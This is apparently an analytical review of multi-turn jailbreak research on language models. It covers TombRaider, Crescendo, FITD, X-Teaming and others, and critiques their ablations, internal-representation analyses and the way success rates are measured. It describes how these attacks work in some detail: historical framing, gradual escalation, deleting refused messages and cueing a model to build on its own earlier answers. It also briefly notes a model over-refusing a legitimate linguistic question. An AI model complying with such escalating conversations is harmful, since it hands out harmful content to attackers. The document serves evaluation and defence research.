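The paper also compares TombRaider with other jailbreaks. On GPT-4o, Red Queen, another multi-turn attack, succeeded in 61.6% of attempts, DeepInception in 26.1% and PAIR in 8.6%. The comparison with PAIR is doubtful because Ding and colleagues describe it as using fixed prompt templates and not adapting, when in fact PAIR uses a second model to rewrite the prompt after each failure. If they ran it as they describe it, they tested a weaker attack than PAIR.

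Two defences reduced TombRaider's success. Self-reminders add instructions to answer responsibly, and in-context defence adds examples of the model refusing harmful requests. In Ding and colleagues' results, PAIR was the only rival attack whose success rate fell below 10% under these defences, and it did so against only four of the six models. Red Queen still succeeded in 18.7% to 44.9% of attempts. These results do not support the statement in their introduction that rival attacks typically fall below 10%.

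TombRaider's success rate stayed above 55% against every defended model, which Ding and colleagues take as evidence that the defences are inadequate. The size of the drop is just as important, because self-reminders cut the success rate on GPT-4o from 98.9% to 63.4% without removing any knowledge from the model. Given a general instruction to be careful, the model could still withhold the content after a historical conversation, and did so in roughly a third of attempts. The team did not test whether the same instructions also made the models refuse ordinary questions about history.

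The reporting seems careless in places. The team ran the conversations in English and Chinese, found nearly identical results and combined them. A table of GPT-4o results is labelled English in the January version, and the same figures are labelled Chinese in the August 2025 version. That table gives a three-round rate of 85.7% for illegal activity, but the combined rate is listed as 100%, which is impossible if either language reached only 85.7%. The error does not affect the five-round rate, which is 100% in both tables, but it makes small differences between models or categories hard to trust.

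### What the ablation tested

TombRaider's follow-up questions begin with a phrase that refers the target model to its previous answers. In the January version, Ding and colleagues explain that they had noticed models rarely refuse questions about the content of their own answers. To test how much the phrase matters, they ran an ablation, repeating the attack without it.

Without it, Llama 3.2 refused in 79.8% of cases, GPT-4o in 57.9%, DeepSeek-v3 in 53.6%, Claude 3.5 in 49.1%, Gemma 2 in 25.3% and Qwen2.5 in 21.7%. Ding and colleagues conclude that coherent framing across several turns is central to the attack.

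The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because the team describes removing a phrase, not the earlier turns. If the software still sent the full conversation, the target model would still receive its previous answers whether or not the new question mentioned them. The result would then show that models respond to an explicit cue to treat a request as a follow-up, but not how much the earlier turns themselves contribute. To measure that, researchers would have to keep the final question and remove or replace the turns before it. *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons* (2026) runs a related test on other multi-turn attacks, leaving the attacker's messages unchanged and measuring how many of the preceding ones can be removed, but it does not discuss TombRaider.

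The ablation results also lack a comparison, because the paper gives neither a refusal rate for the complete attack nor a success rate for the altered one. The complete attack nearly always succeeded within five rounds, so refusals cannot have stopped many of those conversations, but the target may have refused in one round and complied in the next.

The rates of "hallucination" are even harder to interpret. The later paper lacks a definition of the term, but the January version includes one. Evaluators searched the web for the content of a reply and counted the reply as a hallucination if they found nothing relevant. This check is reasonable for a name or a date but works badly for advice that a model has put together itself, because a new combination may be correct without appearing on any web page.

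It is also unclear what the rates are percentages of, because refusals and hallucinations add up to more than 100% for every model except Llama 3.2. If the hallucination rate covers only the replies in which the model answered, GPT-4o's 63.0% applies to the 42.1% of cases it didn't refuse, and it hallucinated in about 27% of all cases. If evaluators labeled some replies as both refusals and hallucinations, that share could be the full 63.0%. Readers therefore can't work out from these rates how many accurate harmful answers remained.

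### Did the history matter?

Two features of the experiment make it difficult to attribute TombRaider's success to its historical content. One is the system prompt, which, in the setup that Ding and colleagues print for the artistic mode, tells the target that it is helping with a discussion of historical and artistic representations. This gives the target a legitimate-sounding reason to answer before the first question.

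Programmers who pay for access to a model can write its system prompt, so they could carry out this attack. A person using an ordinary chat window usually can't replace the provider's system prompt, so the success rates may not apply to them. Ding and colleagues also say the models ran in their default configurations, which is hard to reconcile with custom instructions unless they mean only the other settings. A rerun without the system prompt would take little work, but the paper does not report one.

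The team also did not test a non-historical version of the same conversation. In the beekeeping example, the user could ask about a neighbour's hives instead of a medieval abbey's, still starting with a real case, asking for details and ending with their own garden. If a modern version of TombRaider worked equally well, the gradual questioning would explain the result, whereas a much lower success rate would mean that the historical subject was responsible.

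Ding and colleagues also do not report how often models refused plain requests for their own tasks. They write that models typically refuse unsafe questions asked directly, but they only illustrate this with an example. Their results for MM-SafetyBench, a test set whose text prompts they describe as mostly single-turn and static, suggest that the refusal rate varied greatly. On Llama 3.2, those prompts succeeded in 100% of attempts for health advice, 99.5% for financial advice and 99.3% for government decisions. TombRaider also reached 100% in all three, so a long conversation could hardly have improved on single messages. TombRaider's 100% is more impressive for economic harm, where the single-turn prompts succeeded in only 14.8% of attempts. Even there, the tasks may have differed, because the team matched the two sets by category and not by individual request.

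A fair test would compare four versions of each harmful goal under equal conditions: a plain request, a single historical question, a gradual conversation about a modern case and a gradual conversation about a past one. It would also need a fixed standard for success. *EvalSafetyGap* recommends that studies of multi-turn attacks state whether one harmful response is enough or the attacker must complete a harmful task, and whether the conversation restarts between attempts. For TombRaider, one harmful response was enough, which is much easier to achieve than a complete and workable plan.

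### Evidence from newer models

TombRaider achieved its near-perfect success rates on six models from 2024, so those rates are not a reliable estimate of how often the attack would work now. No one appears to have published a rerun on a model released in 2026, and Ding and colleagues call the attack's effectiveness against future models with adaptive defences uncertain.

The closest evidence on newer text models comes from Said and Sani, who tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus. They wrote 60 harmful requests about matters such as fraud and election interference in West Africa, and put each into English and Hausa and into four time frames, for a total of 480 prompts per model. Across both languages and all three models, 60.0% of answers were unsafe when the request was in the present tense, 84.4% when it was in the past tense, 42.8% when it was in the future tense and 71.9% when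 it mixed past and future.

The past tense had a large effect on every model. In English, it raised the share of unsafe answers from 38.3% to 83.3% for GPT-5.1, from 60.0% to 85.0% for Claude 4.5 Opus and from 73.3% to 91.7% for Gemini 3 Pro. Each prompt was a single message, so earlier turns cannot explain the increase. Questions about the future produced fewer unsafe answers, which suggests that models do not become less cautious whenever a request seems remote from the present.

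This makes it more plausible that the historical subject contributed to TombRaider's success, although Said and Sani cite that attack without testing it. They also ask about the very recent past. In one example, the historical version of a request asks what people did five years ago. A method from then probably still works, so a model that answers may give away present-day knowledge without being asked about the present. The same test with methods from 1850 would be closer to the problem TombRaider tries to solve. The high rate for plain requests also complicates the result, because it means the models were willing to answer many of these questions without the historical framing.

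*PAST2HARM* (Mukhopadhyay, 2026) combined historical framing with several turns, but its targets were image generators, namely Google's Nano Banana Pro, OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 and the older open model SDXL. The attack begins by putting a harmful request into the past tense. If the target refuses, another model rewrites the request with stronger references to a period or to archives. If the target complies, the attack asks for something more extreme. PAST2HARM therefore adds historical framing after a refusal, whereas TombRaider keeps moving towards the present.

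On average, a single past-tense request succeeded on 33.8% of the tasks, and the adaptive version succeeded on 62.3%. As in the text experiments, future-tense requests did worse than past-tense ones. The gain from adaptation combines the effects of stronger historical framing and extra attempts. The paper's figures are also inconsistent. Its abstract gives success rates of 83% for Nano Banana Pro, 67% for GPT-Image-2 and 100% for SDXL, but one of its tables gives 65.9% for SDXL under the adaptive attack. The numbers may come from different turn budgets, though Mukhopadhyay does not explain the difference.

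The experiment also continued after the target first complied. The median severity of the images rose until the sixth step and then declined. In one sequence that began with a campaign to ridicule overweight people, the images gradually became less hostile, and by the sixteenth step they carried messages of self-acceptance.

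## How earlier turns change the model's next answer

The TombRaider results don't show how much the earlier turns contribute to the final answer, because every extra turn also gives the attacker another chance. Researchers have studied the effect of earlier turns more closely with Crescendo, an older attack that works with any subject.

Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024), in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*, describe a method in which the attacker opens with a general question related to the goal. Each later message builds on the model's last reply, for example by asking for more detail on the second item in a list, or for the same text in an angrier tone. The model writes the sensitive material, and the attacker mostly refers to it with words like "it" and "that". Russinovich and colleagues compare this to the foot-in-the-door tactic, in which a person who has agreed to a small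 request becomes more likely to agree to a larger one.

History is a convenient starting point for a multi-turn jailbreak. In one published conversation, Gemini Ultra answers a question about improvised equipment in the Spanish Civil War, then one about the origin of a particular weapon, and finally explains how people made it at the time. TombRaider would have continued with questions about modern materials.

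The team also automated the attack, using GPT-4 to write the messages. When the target refuses, the software deletes the refused message and tries a different one, up to ten times. The target's input therefore never contains its own refusals, and a conversation that shows five turns with no refusals may have taken ten calls to the target.

### Skipping turns in a harmless conversation

To find out why the attack works, Russinovich and colleagues used Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta whose next-token probabilities they could read. They began with a friendly sentence addressed to a man called Frank and measured how likely the model was to continue with a swear word. The probability rose as they added angrier sentences. Pretraining alone would produce this effect, since swearing is more common in angry text than in friendly text.

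The main test used a conversation of three messages. In message A, the user asks for a short history of English profanity. In B, the user asks for a short history of one particular swear word, and in C, for a paragraph "using it". Llama 2 usually began refusals with "I", as in "I cannot", and compliant answers with "Sure", so the researchers treated the probability of "I" as the first token as the chance of failure and the probability of "Sure" as the chance of success.

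| Messages sent | Compliance with the last message |
|---|---|
| B | 36.2% |
| A, B | 99.99% |
| B, C | 17.3% |
| A, B, C | 99.9% |
| A, B, then C with the word named | Under 1% |

Message B went from probable refusal to near-certain compliance only because A came before it. More surprisingly, naming the swear word in the last row reduces compliance from 99.9% to under 1%, even though the earlier turns are the same as in the row above, where "it" can only mean that word. Earlier compliance was evidently not enough to make the model accept any later request. Its refusals seem to have depended heavily on whether the user's latest message contained a particular word. TombRaider's ablation fits this pattern, since the targets often refused once the questions no longer referred to their previous answers.

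The 17.3% for C after B alone is harder to explain. The model had already written a history of the word before it received C, so the meaning of "it" was just as clear as in the full conversation. Message A may have changed how the model treated everything after it. Or the model may have answered B differently without A, perhaps with more warnings, and that may have affected its response to C. The paper does not state whether the answer to B was the same in both conversations.

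B is also a legitimate question about the history of a word, so a model that usually refuses it is over-refusing. Message A may simply have made it clearer that the user was interested in language, and clarifying ambiguous requests is one of the main benefits of context. The jump from 36.2% to 99.99% is therefore weak evidence that earlier turns can lead a model to cause real harm.

In a follow-up test, the team kept only the first sentence of the model's last answer before C, then the first two, and so on. The probability of compliance rose as they included more of the answer, except when the added sentence described the word as controversial. The fourth sentence had the largest effect, but the probability still climbed to 100% without it. Removing other influential sentences gave similar results, so the effect came from the accumulated text rather than from any one sentence.

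These results all come from one conversation about swearing, with one model from 2023. The first token is also a rough measure of compliance, because a helpful answer can begin with "I" and an evasive one with "Sure". The team read the 99.99% figure directly from the model's output, but it could be quite different if the same messages were worded another way.

*Automating Deception* (2025) compared attacks with and without their conversation history on a wider range of models, and the effect of the history varied greatly. It raised the success rate for illegal activities on GPT-4o Mini from 0.70% to 33.50%. For offensive content, however, GPT-4o and GPT-5 Mini were less likely to comply with the history than without it. Gemini 2.5 Flash almost never complied even with the history, at 0.20% for illegal activities and 0.00% for offensive content, and Claude 3 Haiku averaged 1.35%.

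The large increase for GPT-4o Mini may overstate the effect of history on the model's willingness to answer. If the final message relies on earlier turns for its meaning, a model that receives it alone may fail to produce harmful content because the request is unclear. The drop for offensive content is easier to interpret, since lost meaning cannot explain why a message works better alone. An attacker's gradual approach can evidently make the purpose clearer and cause the model to refuse.

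### Measuring the effect inside the model

Each layer of a model turns every token into a long list of numbers, called an internal representation. If harmful and harmless text produce systematically different lists, researchers can train a classifier to tell the two apart and then apply it to a jailbreak.

Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, did this with the standard Llama-3-8B and a version given extra training, known as circuit breakers, to disrupt harmful output while the model generates it. They trained the classifiers on 2,400 harmless and 2,400 harmful exchanges, each with one message and one reply. The classifiers were more than 99% accurate on tokens from the test portion of this data.

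The team then took five Crescendo conversations that had succeeded against the circuit-breaker model. They kept the final harmful answer fixed, word for word, and varied how many of the latest turns came with it. Their measure was

$$h(k) = \frac{\text{tokens of the final answer classified as harmful, given the last } k \text{ turns}}{\text{all tokens of the final answer}}.$$

With k = 1, the model receives only the last message and its answer. As k increased, the harmful share, h(k), tended to fall, usually most sharply when the team added one earlier turn. Replacing the whole conversation with a direct statement of the goal raised the harmful share considerably. So the same answer looked more like harmless text to the classifier after a gradual conversation than after a direct request.

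Bullwinkel and colleagues offer a possible explanation for why the model keeps answering. No single message contains explicitly harmful content, so the model's internal state stays close to the states that harmless exchanges produce. By the last turn, the model has all the context it needs to write the harmful answer, but its state is still closer to those of harmless exchanges than to those of harmful ones.

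They also tested which parts of the conversation cause the shift. When they put the entire history, including the model's replies, into one user message, the attack generally still worked, with nearly identical results. The content of the conversation seems to matter much more than its division into turns. In practice, an attacker would still need separate turns to get the model to write the intermediate answers.

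In another test, they blocked the influence of the model's earlier replies on its final answer. In some conversations the harmful share increased, as Russinovich, Salem and Eldan's account would predict. In others it hardly changed, which suggests that the user's messages were mainly responsible. So the model's own replies can help a Crescendo attack succeed, but they were not essential to the shift in every one of the five conversations.

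Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that the classifiers may be responding to something other than harmfulness. The classifiers were trained on single exchanges, so a longer input of any kind might make an answer look less like the harmful examples. A useful control would place an equally long conversation about an unrelated harmless subject before the same answer. The measurements also come from running the model over an existing answer, so they do not prove that the model's internal state caused it to write that answer.

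Husieva and Alvarez (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They studied three models from different developers, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, under three attacks. Besides Crescendo, they used ActorAttack, which approaches the goal through a network of characters connected to it, and X-Teaming, in which several AI agents plan and carry out a strategy.

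They measured the representation at the end of the user's message, before the model begins its reply. From harmful and harmless examples, they computed the two average representations and the difference between them:

$$v = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}, \qquad \text{score}(x) = v \cdot x.$$

A representation x gets a high score if it lies far in the harmful direction. Husieva and Alvarez measured how well the scores separate the two groups using the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful example scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

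Separation was weak in the early turns and improved as the conversations went on, especially for Crescendo and ActorAttack. Husieva and Alvarez conclude that multi-turn attacks do not succeed by preventing the model from representing harmfulness internally. They also compared successful with failed attacks and found that the direction separating the two was only weakly aligned with the harmfulness direction. These results agree with earlier research on single messages, in which a model could represent a request as harmful internally and still comply.

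Both sets of findings can be true. Bullwinkel and colleagues asked whether the final answer resembles harmful or harmless single exchanges, while Husieva and Alvarez asked whether harmful conversations can be told apart from harmless ones. A harmful conversation could fall on the harmless side of a boundary drawn for single messages and still be easy to distinguish from a harmless conversation of the same length. In that case, the information needed to refuse is present late in the conversation, but refusal training has not taught the model to act on it.

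When putting the conversation into one message, Bullwinkel and colleagues found almost no change, while Husieva and Alvarez found that harmful and harmless cases generally became harder to separate. The results may differ because one team looked at the answer and the other at the user's message. The sample may also explain the difference, since five hand-made conversations with two versions of the same model are little evidence for a general rule.

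Husieva and Alvarez note that the improvement over time may occur because later messages state the harmful aim more openly. That cannot be the whole explanation, because removing the history generally made the last message harder to classify. But their evidence is correlational too. To show that a particular direction controls refusal during these attacks, they would have to change the representation along that direction and see whether the model's answer changes.

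### Conversation or repeated attempts

A simpler explanation for the success of multi-turn attacks is that they give the attacker more tries. The conversation itself deserves credit only if an attack over n turns succeeds more often than n separate messages in new conversations. The combined chance of success for those separate messages follows from the same formula as in the DeepSeek-v3 calculation. *AutoAdv* (2025) reports that an automated attack succeeded 86% of the time over five turns and 35% of the time in a single turn, and attributes the difference to gradual steering and a weakening of the model's defences. But at least one of five independent tries with a 35% chance each would succeed about 88% of the time, since $1 - 0.65^5 \approx 0.88$. This assumes that every goal is equally easy, which is unlikely, so the true figure for repeated single messages would probably be lower. Even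 so, the two rates alone cannot rule out that the extra tries account for most of the difference.

The same problem affects comparisons between multi-turn attacks. Zhang and colleagues point out that one method may beat another because of better messages, better decisions about when to change course, or a larger search budget. In Crescendo's tests on GPT-4, an average of 56.2% of runs succeeded, but repeating each task ten times produced at least one success on 98% of the tasks.

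*Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2025) compared single-turn and multi-turn versions of attacks that learn from the target's replies. Which version did better depended on the task and the target model. Later turns always uncovered some new failures, but this took a considerable number of queries to the target.

#### Evidence that the order of the questions matters

The systematic review that formalised multi-turn attacks as a loop of attacker, target and judge also includes controlled experiments on this question. The reviewers compare two hypotheses. The accumulation hypothesis is that a long conversation weakens the model's safety behaviour whatever it contains. The organisation hypothesis is that the effect depends on how the attacker arranges the harmful intent across the turns.

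Their first experiment used FITD, an attack named after the foot-in-the-door tactic. The attacker starts with safe, related questions and gradually moves to more sensitive ones. They compared FITD with asking the harmful question directly and with persistence, their term for repeating a refused request in slightly different words. The table gives the share of requests that succeeded.

| Target | Direct request | Persistence | FITD |
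|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 34% | 37% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43% | 45% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 12% | 18% | 71% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5% | 9% | 44% |

Persistence produces conversations about as long as FITD's and gives the attacker several tries, yet it barely outperformed a single direct request. FITD did much better on every model, which is strong evidence against the idea that any long conversation is enough to jailbreak a model.

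It is less decisive against repeated attempts. On GPT-4o, two independent tries with a 12% chance each would succeed about 23% of the time, which is more than persistence achieved with its full allowance. Persistence may have fallen short because GPT-4o answers a few of the requests readily and refuses the rest every time, or because refusals accumulate in the conversation. A model that has just refused several times has a strong pattern to continue, and Crescendo deletes refused messages to keep refusals out of the context. Restarting the conversation after each refusal would test repeated attempts more fairly, as would letting the attacker rewrite the request thoroughly instead of making minor changes.

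The second experiment changes the order of the earlier questions. It uses MRCJ, an attack that takes preparatory questions from a set labelled by how malicious they are, then makes a harmful request from AdvBench. The reviewers tried three arrangements with the same number of turns on seven models: questions of steadily increasing malice, repeated questions of low malice, and questions of different levels in random order.

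| Target | Increasing | Low throughout | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 96% | 96% | 24% |
| Vicuna-13B | 100% | 100% | 28% |
| Mistral | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| ChatGLM | 74% | 66% | 60% |
| Qwen2 | 100% | 96% | 94% |
| Llama-3 | 82% | 46% | 48% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 72% | 48% | 66% |

Averaged over the seven models, the rates are 89%, 77% and 60%. No arrangement beat increasing malice on any model, which the reviewers take as support for the organisation hypothesis. But on both Vicuna models, mild questions worked as well as increasingly malicious ones, so related context was enough without escalation. On Mistral, random order worked as well as increasing malice. Increasing malice had a large advantage over both alternatives only on Llama-3.

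The experiment is also fairly small. All the rates are multiples of two percentage points, which suggests 50 requests per condition, and at that size a rate near 50% has a standard error of about seven points. A further experiment compared seven ways of spacing the escalation over four steps. An evenly rising schedule succeeded on 96% of requests against ChatGLM, compared with 74% for what appears to be much the same schedule in the table, and on 68% against Llama-3, compared with 82%. Differences of ten or fifteen points between arrangements are therefore weak evidence that one works better than another.

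In that further experiment, even spacing had the highest average success, at 90%, but the attack did better against Llama-3, at 96%, when it escalated little in the middle and made a large jump at the end. The reviewers suggest that keeping the early replies harmless avoids triggering the model's defences too soon. If so, an attack can succeed without steady escalation, using a long harmless stretch followed by a fairly abrupt request.

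Two other experiments in the review suggest that the number of tries and their content both contribute. ActorAttack explores several routes to the same goal, and adding routes raised its success rate until the gains levelled off. According to the reviewers, extra routes mainly increase the chance of finding one that works. Removing the step-by-step development within each route reduced success substantially. With X-Teaming, the reviewers kept the turn limit and number of retries constant and compared increasingly capable planning methods. Success rose from 54% to 82% on GPT-4o and from 27% to 47% on Gemini 3.1 Flash, so the number of tries cannot account for that increase.

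#### Evidence that much of the conversation is unnecessary

If a carefully ordered conversation is essential, removing its first half should ruin the attack. *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons* tested this by replaying successful attacks. The researchers took the attacker's messages, removed some from the beginning, sent the rest unchanged in a new conversation and let the target write new replies. The effective horizon is the smallest number of final messages that still gets the original result:

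$$H = \min\{k : \tilde v_k \ge v - \epsilon\},$$

where v is the original attack's score from the judge, $\tilde v_k$ is the score after replaying only the last k messages, and ε is the loss of score that the researchers allow.

For attacks of three to five turns, H averaged only about 50% to 60% of the original length. In a larger test of X-Teaming on 1,500 harmful tasks, H averaged 51% of the original length, or between two and three messages, for the 111 attacks that succeeded after five turns. For two-turn attacks, H can only be one or two, so the reported averages imply that the last message alone was enough in 54% of successful attacks by X-Teaming and 64% of those by TROJail, which trains its attacker by reinforcement learning.

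A shorter history can even help the attacker. The researchers took attacks that had failed after five turns and gave them up to five more. One version continued from the complete conversation, and another went back to the highest-scoring turn and kept only the messages needed to reach that score again. For X-Teaming, averaged over six models, the complete conversation added 8.8 percentage points to the success rate, and the shortened one added 17.4. On GPT-5.6 Luna, a recent model, the total success rate reached 22.0% with the complete history and 33.9% with the shortened one.

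This counts against the accumulation hypothesis, which predicts that a longer conversation would work better. It is compatible with the organisation hypothesis, because the shortened attacks usually still need more than one message and those messages keep their order. The researchers distinguish recovering an attack from discovering it. An attacker may have needed the early turns to learn which later questions would work, but once those questions exist, the attack may work without the early turns.

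There is also a statistical reason to suspect that the true horizons are longer. The method reports the shortest sequence that succeeds on replay, and replies vary from one attempt to the next. Imagine a five-message attack in which each of the four shorter versions has only a 20% chance of success. If the researchers try each version once, the probability that at least one succeeds by luck is

$$1 - 0.8^4 \approx 0.59.$$

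The attack would then appear compressible in 59% of cases, even though each shortened version usually fails. The researchers acknowledge that repeated replays would give more reliable estimates. Searching for a shorter history also requires extra calls to the target, and these additional tries might explain part of its advantage in the continuation test.

*PsychJail* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests an attacker trained to use 40 persuasion techniques. The attacker had up to five turns against each of four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Between 63% and 71% of the harmful requests succeeded in the first turn, depending on the model. These made up roughly two thirds to five sixths of all the attack's successes.

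This timing largely reflects how the attacker was trained, so it is weak evidence that the models are most vulnerable at the start or that the conversation adds little. The training reward for a success at turn t was proportional to 1/t, so a success in the first turn earned five times as much as one in the fifth. Feng and colleagues say that they designed the reward to produce early successes. When they removed this weighting in a test on Qwen2.5, successes came later and the average success rate fell only slightly, from 93.0% to 90.4%.

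The experiment shows that a trained attacker can often achieve in one message what other methods spread over several. Later turns still add to the success rate, which rose against Mistral-7B from 63% after one turn to 91% after two. That increase could come from the first exchange's effect on the second or just from having a second try, and the results do not separate the two.

The attack also provides little evidence about gradual persuasion, because an attacker with a strong incentive to finish quickly has little reason to use it. Storytelling and logical argument were among its most effective techniques. Techniques based on commitment or relationships, including foot-in-the-door, accounted for 7.8% of successes against Mistral-7B and at most 2.5% against each of the other models. Feng and colleagues warn that the attacker chose which techniques to use and that later turns included only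 the requests left after the first, so these shares do not measure how well each technique would work under equal conditions.

Their comparison with other attacks, which used the same targets and judge, also shows that several turns do not guarantee success. Single-turn attacks had average success rates between 39% and 64%, while multi-turn attacks ranged from 6% to 87%. ReNeLLM, which sends a single disguised request, did better on average than two of the seven multi-turn methods.

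### An experiment that would decide the matter

Some studies have begun to equalise the number of attempts. *MultiBreak* (2026) gives single-turn and multi-turn attacks one attempt each at the same harmful goals, and finds that multi-turn attacks expose more failures. But one multi-turn attempt contains up to six messages, so the target still produces more replies. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) comes closer to a fair design by giving single-turn methods roughly as many calls to the target as multi-turn ones. PAIR, for example, can query the target five times, but each query leaves out the earlier attempts.

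A decisive experiment would extend this approach to four conditions that share the same goals, attacker model, judge and number of calls to the target. Refused calls would count toward that number even if the attacker later deletes them from the conversation.

| Condition | What the target receives |
|---|---|
| Repeated request | The same plain request, each time in a new conversation |
| Rewritten request | One message in a new conversation, improved after each failure |
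| Gradual conversation | Related questions that lead towards the goal |
| Filler conversation | Unrelated harmless turns of equal length, then the harmful request |

If rewritten requests succeeded as often as gradual conversations, the advantage of multi-turn attacks would come from having more tries and learning from failures. If both kinds of conversation did better than rewritten requests by about the same amount, length alone could explain the gain. If only the gradual conversations did better, that would mean the content of the earlier turns makes the model more likely to answer.

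The last result would still be ambiguous, because a gradual conversation may help the attacker find a better final question. To test this, the researchers could take the final question from each successful conversation and reword it so that it makes sense alone. They would then collect perhaps 100 replies to the reworded question with the full history, 100 with the earlier turns in a different order, and 100 with no history. Because the question would be the same each time, any difference in the success rate would come from the effect of the history on the target. The judge should see only the final question and the reply, so that a suspicious-looking history cannot influence the score.

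The most informative goals to test would be those where the plain request always fails. If it fails 100 times out of 100, its true success rate is very probably below 3%, and the chance that at least one of five independent tries succeeds would then be less than 15%. If a five-turn conversation regularly got an answer to such a request, repeated tries alone would not explain its success.

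## How success is measured

An attack success rate depends on what researchers count as an attempt and what they count as a success, so the same attack can have very different rates.

### The choices behind a rate

Success can be measured per attempt (one complete conversation) or per task (one harmful goal, which the attacker may pursue in several conversations). Researchers also choose the turn limit, the judge, the threshold for success, how many conversations the attacker may start for each task, and whether it may withdraw refused messages, as it can in Crescendo.

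Even tests of the same attack differ on these points. In *PSYCHOPASS*, Ozmen and Majumdar (2026) ran Crescendo 7,525 times against four open-weight models to collect data for an early-warning system. The table compares their choices with those in the original Crescendo tests and the TombRaider tests.

| Choice | Crescendo, original tests | TombRaider | Crescendo, later tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Attempts, with tasks as a second figure | Attempts | Attempts |
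| Turn budget | 10 | 5, with results after 3 | 8 |
| Conversations per task | 10 | Not reported | 2 |
| Refused messages the attacker may withdraw | Up to 10 | Not reported | Up to 2 |
| Judge | GPT-4, with a second GPT-4 check | Two project researchers | gpt-oss-120b |
| Threshold | Yes or no | Harmful or not harmful | Above 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1 |

In the later tests, 69.6% of attempts succeeded. Of the 2,926 conversations that lasted at least six turns, 21.9% succeeded, accounting for about 640 of the roughly 5,240 successes. A five-turn limit would therefore have lowered the success rate to about 61%, assuming the attacker had written the same messages. The turn limit had a far larger effect on TombRaider's success rate against DeepSeek-v3, which more than quadrupled between the third and fifth rounds.

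Russinovich and colleagues measured the effect of withdrawing refused messages, using GPT-4 and 15 tasks of their own. Without withdrawals, a task on election misinformation still succeeded in every run, but one on extremist propaganda was difficult. Raising the limit from ten rounds to twenty partly made up for the lack of withdrawals. In their published algorithm, a withdrawn message still counts as a round.

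The later tests had a higher success rate than the original 56.2% on GPT-4, even though they allowed fewer turns and fewer withdrawals. This could be because the targets were less resistant, the tasks were easier or the judge was more lenient. Ozmen and Majumdar acknowledge that they did not examine how much their results depend on the judge or the threshold.

### Attempts and tasks

Suppose that researchers make m attempts at each of n tasks, and let $y_{ij}$ be 1 if attempt j at task i succeeds and 0 if it fails. The success rates per attempt and per task are

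$$A_{\text{attempt}} = \frac{1}{nm}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m} y_{ij}, \qquad A_{\text{task}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_j\, y_{ij}.$$

The success rate per attempt estimates how often a single conversation works. The rate per task estimates the share of goals a persistent attacker can reach, and it can rise but not fall as the number of attempts grows.

Russinovich and colleagues' figures for GPT-4, 56.2% of attempts and 98% of tasks, come from ten attempts at each of 50 AdvBench tasks, of which only one never succeeded. If every task had the same 56.2% chance on each attempt, the expected rate per task would be

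$$1-(1-0.562)^{10} \approx 0.9997.$$

If all 50 tasks were equally hard, the chance that even one would fail ten times in a row would be only about 1%. One such task is limited evidence that difficulty varies, but the team's test on 100 HarmBench tasks also supports this conclusion. In that test, 63.2% of attempts succeeded, but nine tasks never did. If all 100 tasks were equally hard, even one that never succeeded would have been very unlikely, so some must be much harder than others.

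For a given average success rate per attempt, the rate per task is lower when some tasks are harder than others. Suppose attempts succeed 90% of the time on half the tasks and 10% of the time on the other half, for an average of 50%. With ten attempts per task, at least one would succeed on practically all the easy tasks but on only 65% of the hard ones, so the rate per task would be about 83%. If every attempt had a 50% chance on every task, the rate per task would be 99.9%.

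The difference is clear in the results for the other attacks that the team ran ten times against GPT-4. One is the Contextual Interaction Attack, in which the attacker asks a prepared series of related questions before the harmful one.

| Attack | Attempts that succeeded | Tasks that succeeded at least once | Expected tasks if all were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 56.2% | 98% | 99.97% |
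| PAIR | 40.0% | 76% | 99.4% |
| Many-shot jailbreaking | 37.0% | 86% | 99.0% |
| Contextual Interaction Attack | 35.6% | 82% | 98.8% |

Whether success is counted by attempt or by task also affects the ranking. PAIR comes second by attempts and last by tasks, apparently because it works reliably on some goals and hardly ever on others. If a paper reports only one of these columns, its choice affects how well PAIR appears to perform.

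The size of Crescendo's lead also depends on how it is calculated. The paper's abstract reports an improvement of 29% to 61% on GPT-4, which is the gap between the success rates divided by Crescendo's own rate. The usual method divides the gap by the other attack's rate, which gives an improvement of 41% over PAIR and 155% over Chain of Attack, the weakest of the other attacks, with a success rate of 22%.

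In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found more serious mismatches in published work. One study reported success rates of 89% for its own method, Generation Exploitation, and 31% for GCG, a method that adds an optimised string of characters to the prompt. GCG got one reply per prompt, while Generation Exploitation got 392 replies under 49 settings, and a scoring model chose the most promising one for the judge. A prompt with a 1% chance of success per reply would succeed at least once in 392 replies about 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival under one medical treatment with three-year survival under another.

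Researchers tested how well plain requests work when the attacker repeats them. They sent 160 requests to Llama 2 7B without any jailbreak and collected 50 replies to each at a very high temperature, which makes less probable tokens more likely. At least one reply counted as a success for 83% of the requests. In an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreaks, with about 50 tries each, the best method reached 88% on the same model and most of the others stayed below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the gap between 83% and 88% means little. But a new attack that reports its best result out of many tries should at least beat repeated plain requests under the same judge.

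### What counts as a harmful answer

Judges can apply at least four standards to a reply, from lenient to strict. The table shows how each standard applies to the final reply in TombRaider's published conversation about the bank robber John Dillinger.

| Standard | What the judge asks | Dillinger conversation |
|---|---|---|
| No refusal | Did the model answer? | Yes |
| On topic | Does the answer deal with the harmful goal? | Yes |
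| Accurate | Are the claims true and would the steps work? | Broadly true, but no steps to check |
| Useful for harm | Does it help more than a web search would? | No |

The software that ran the attack classified this conversation as a success, even though ChatGPT's reasons why robbing banks has become harder would be familiar to any newspaper reader. Whether the conversation was a jailbreak therefore depends almost entirely on how success is defined.

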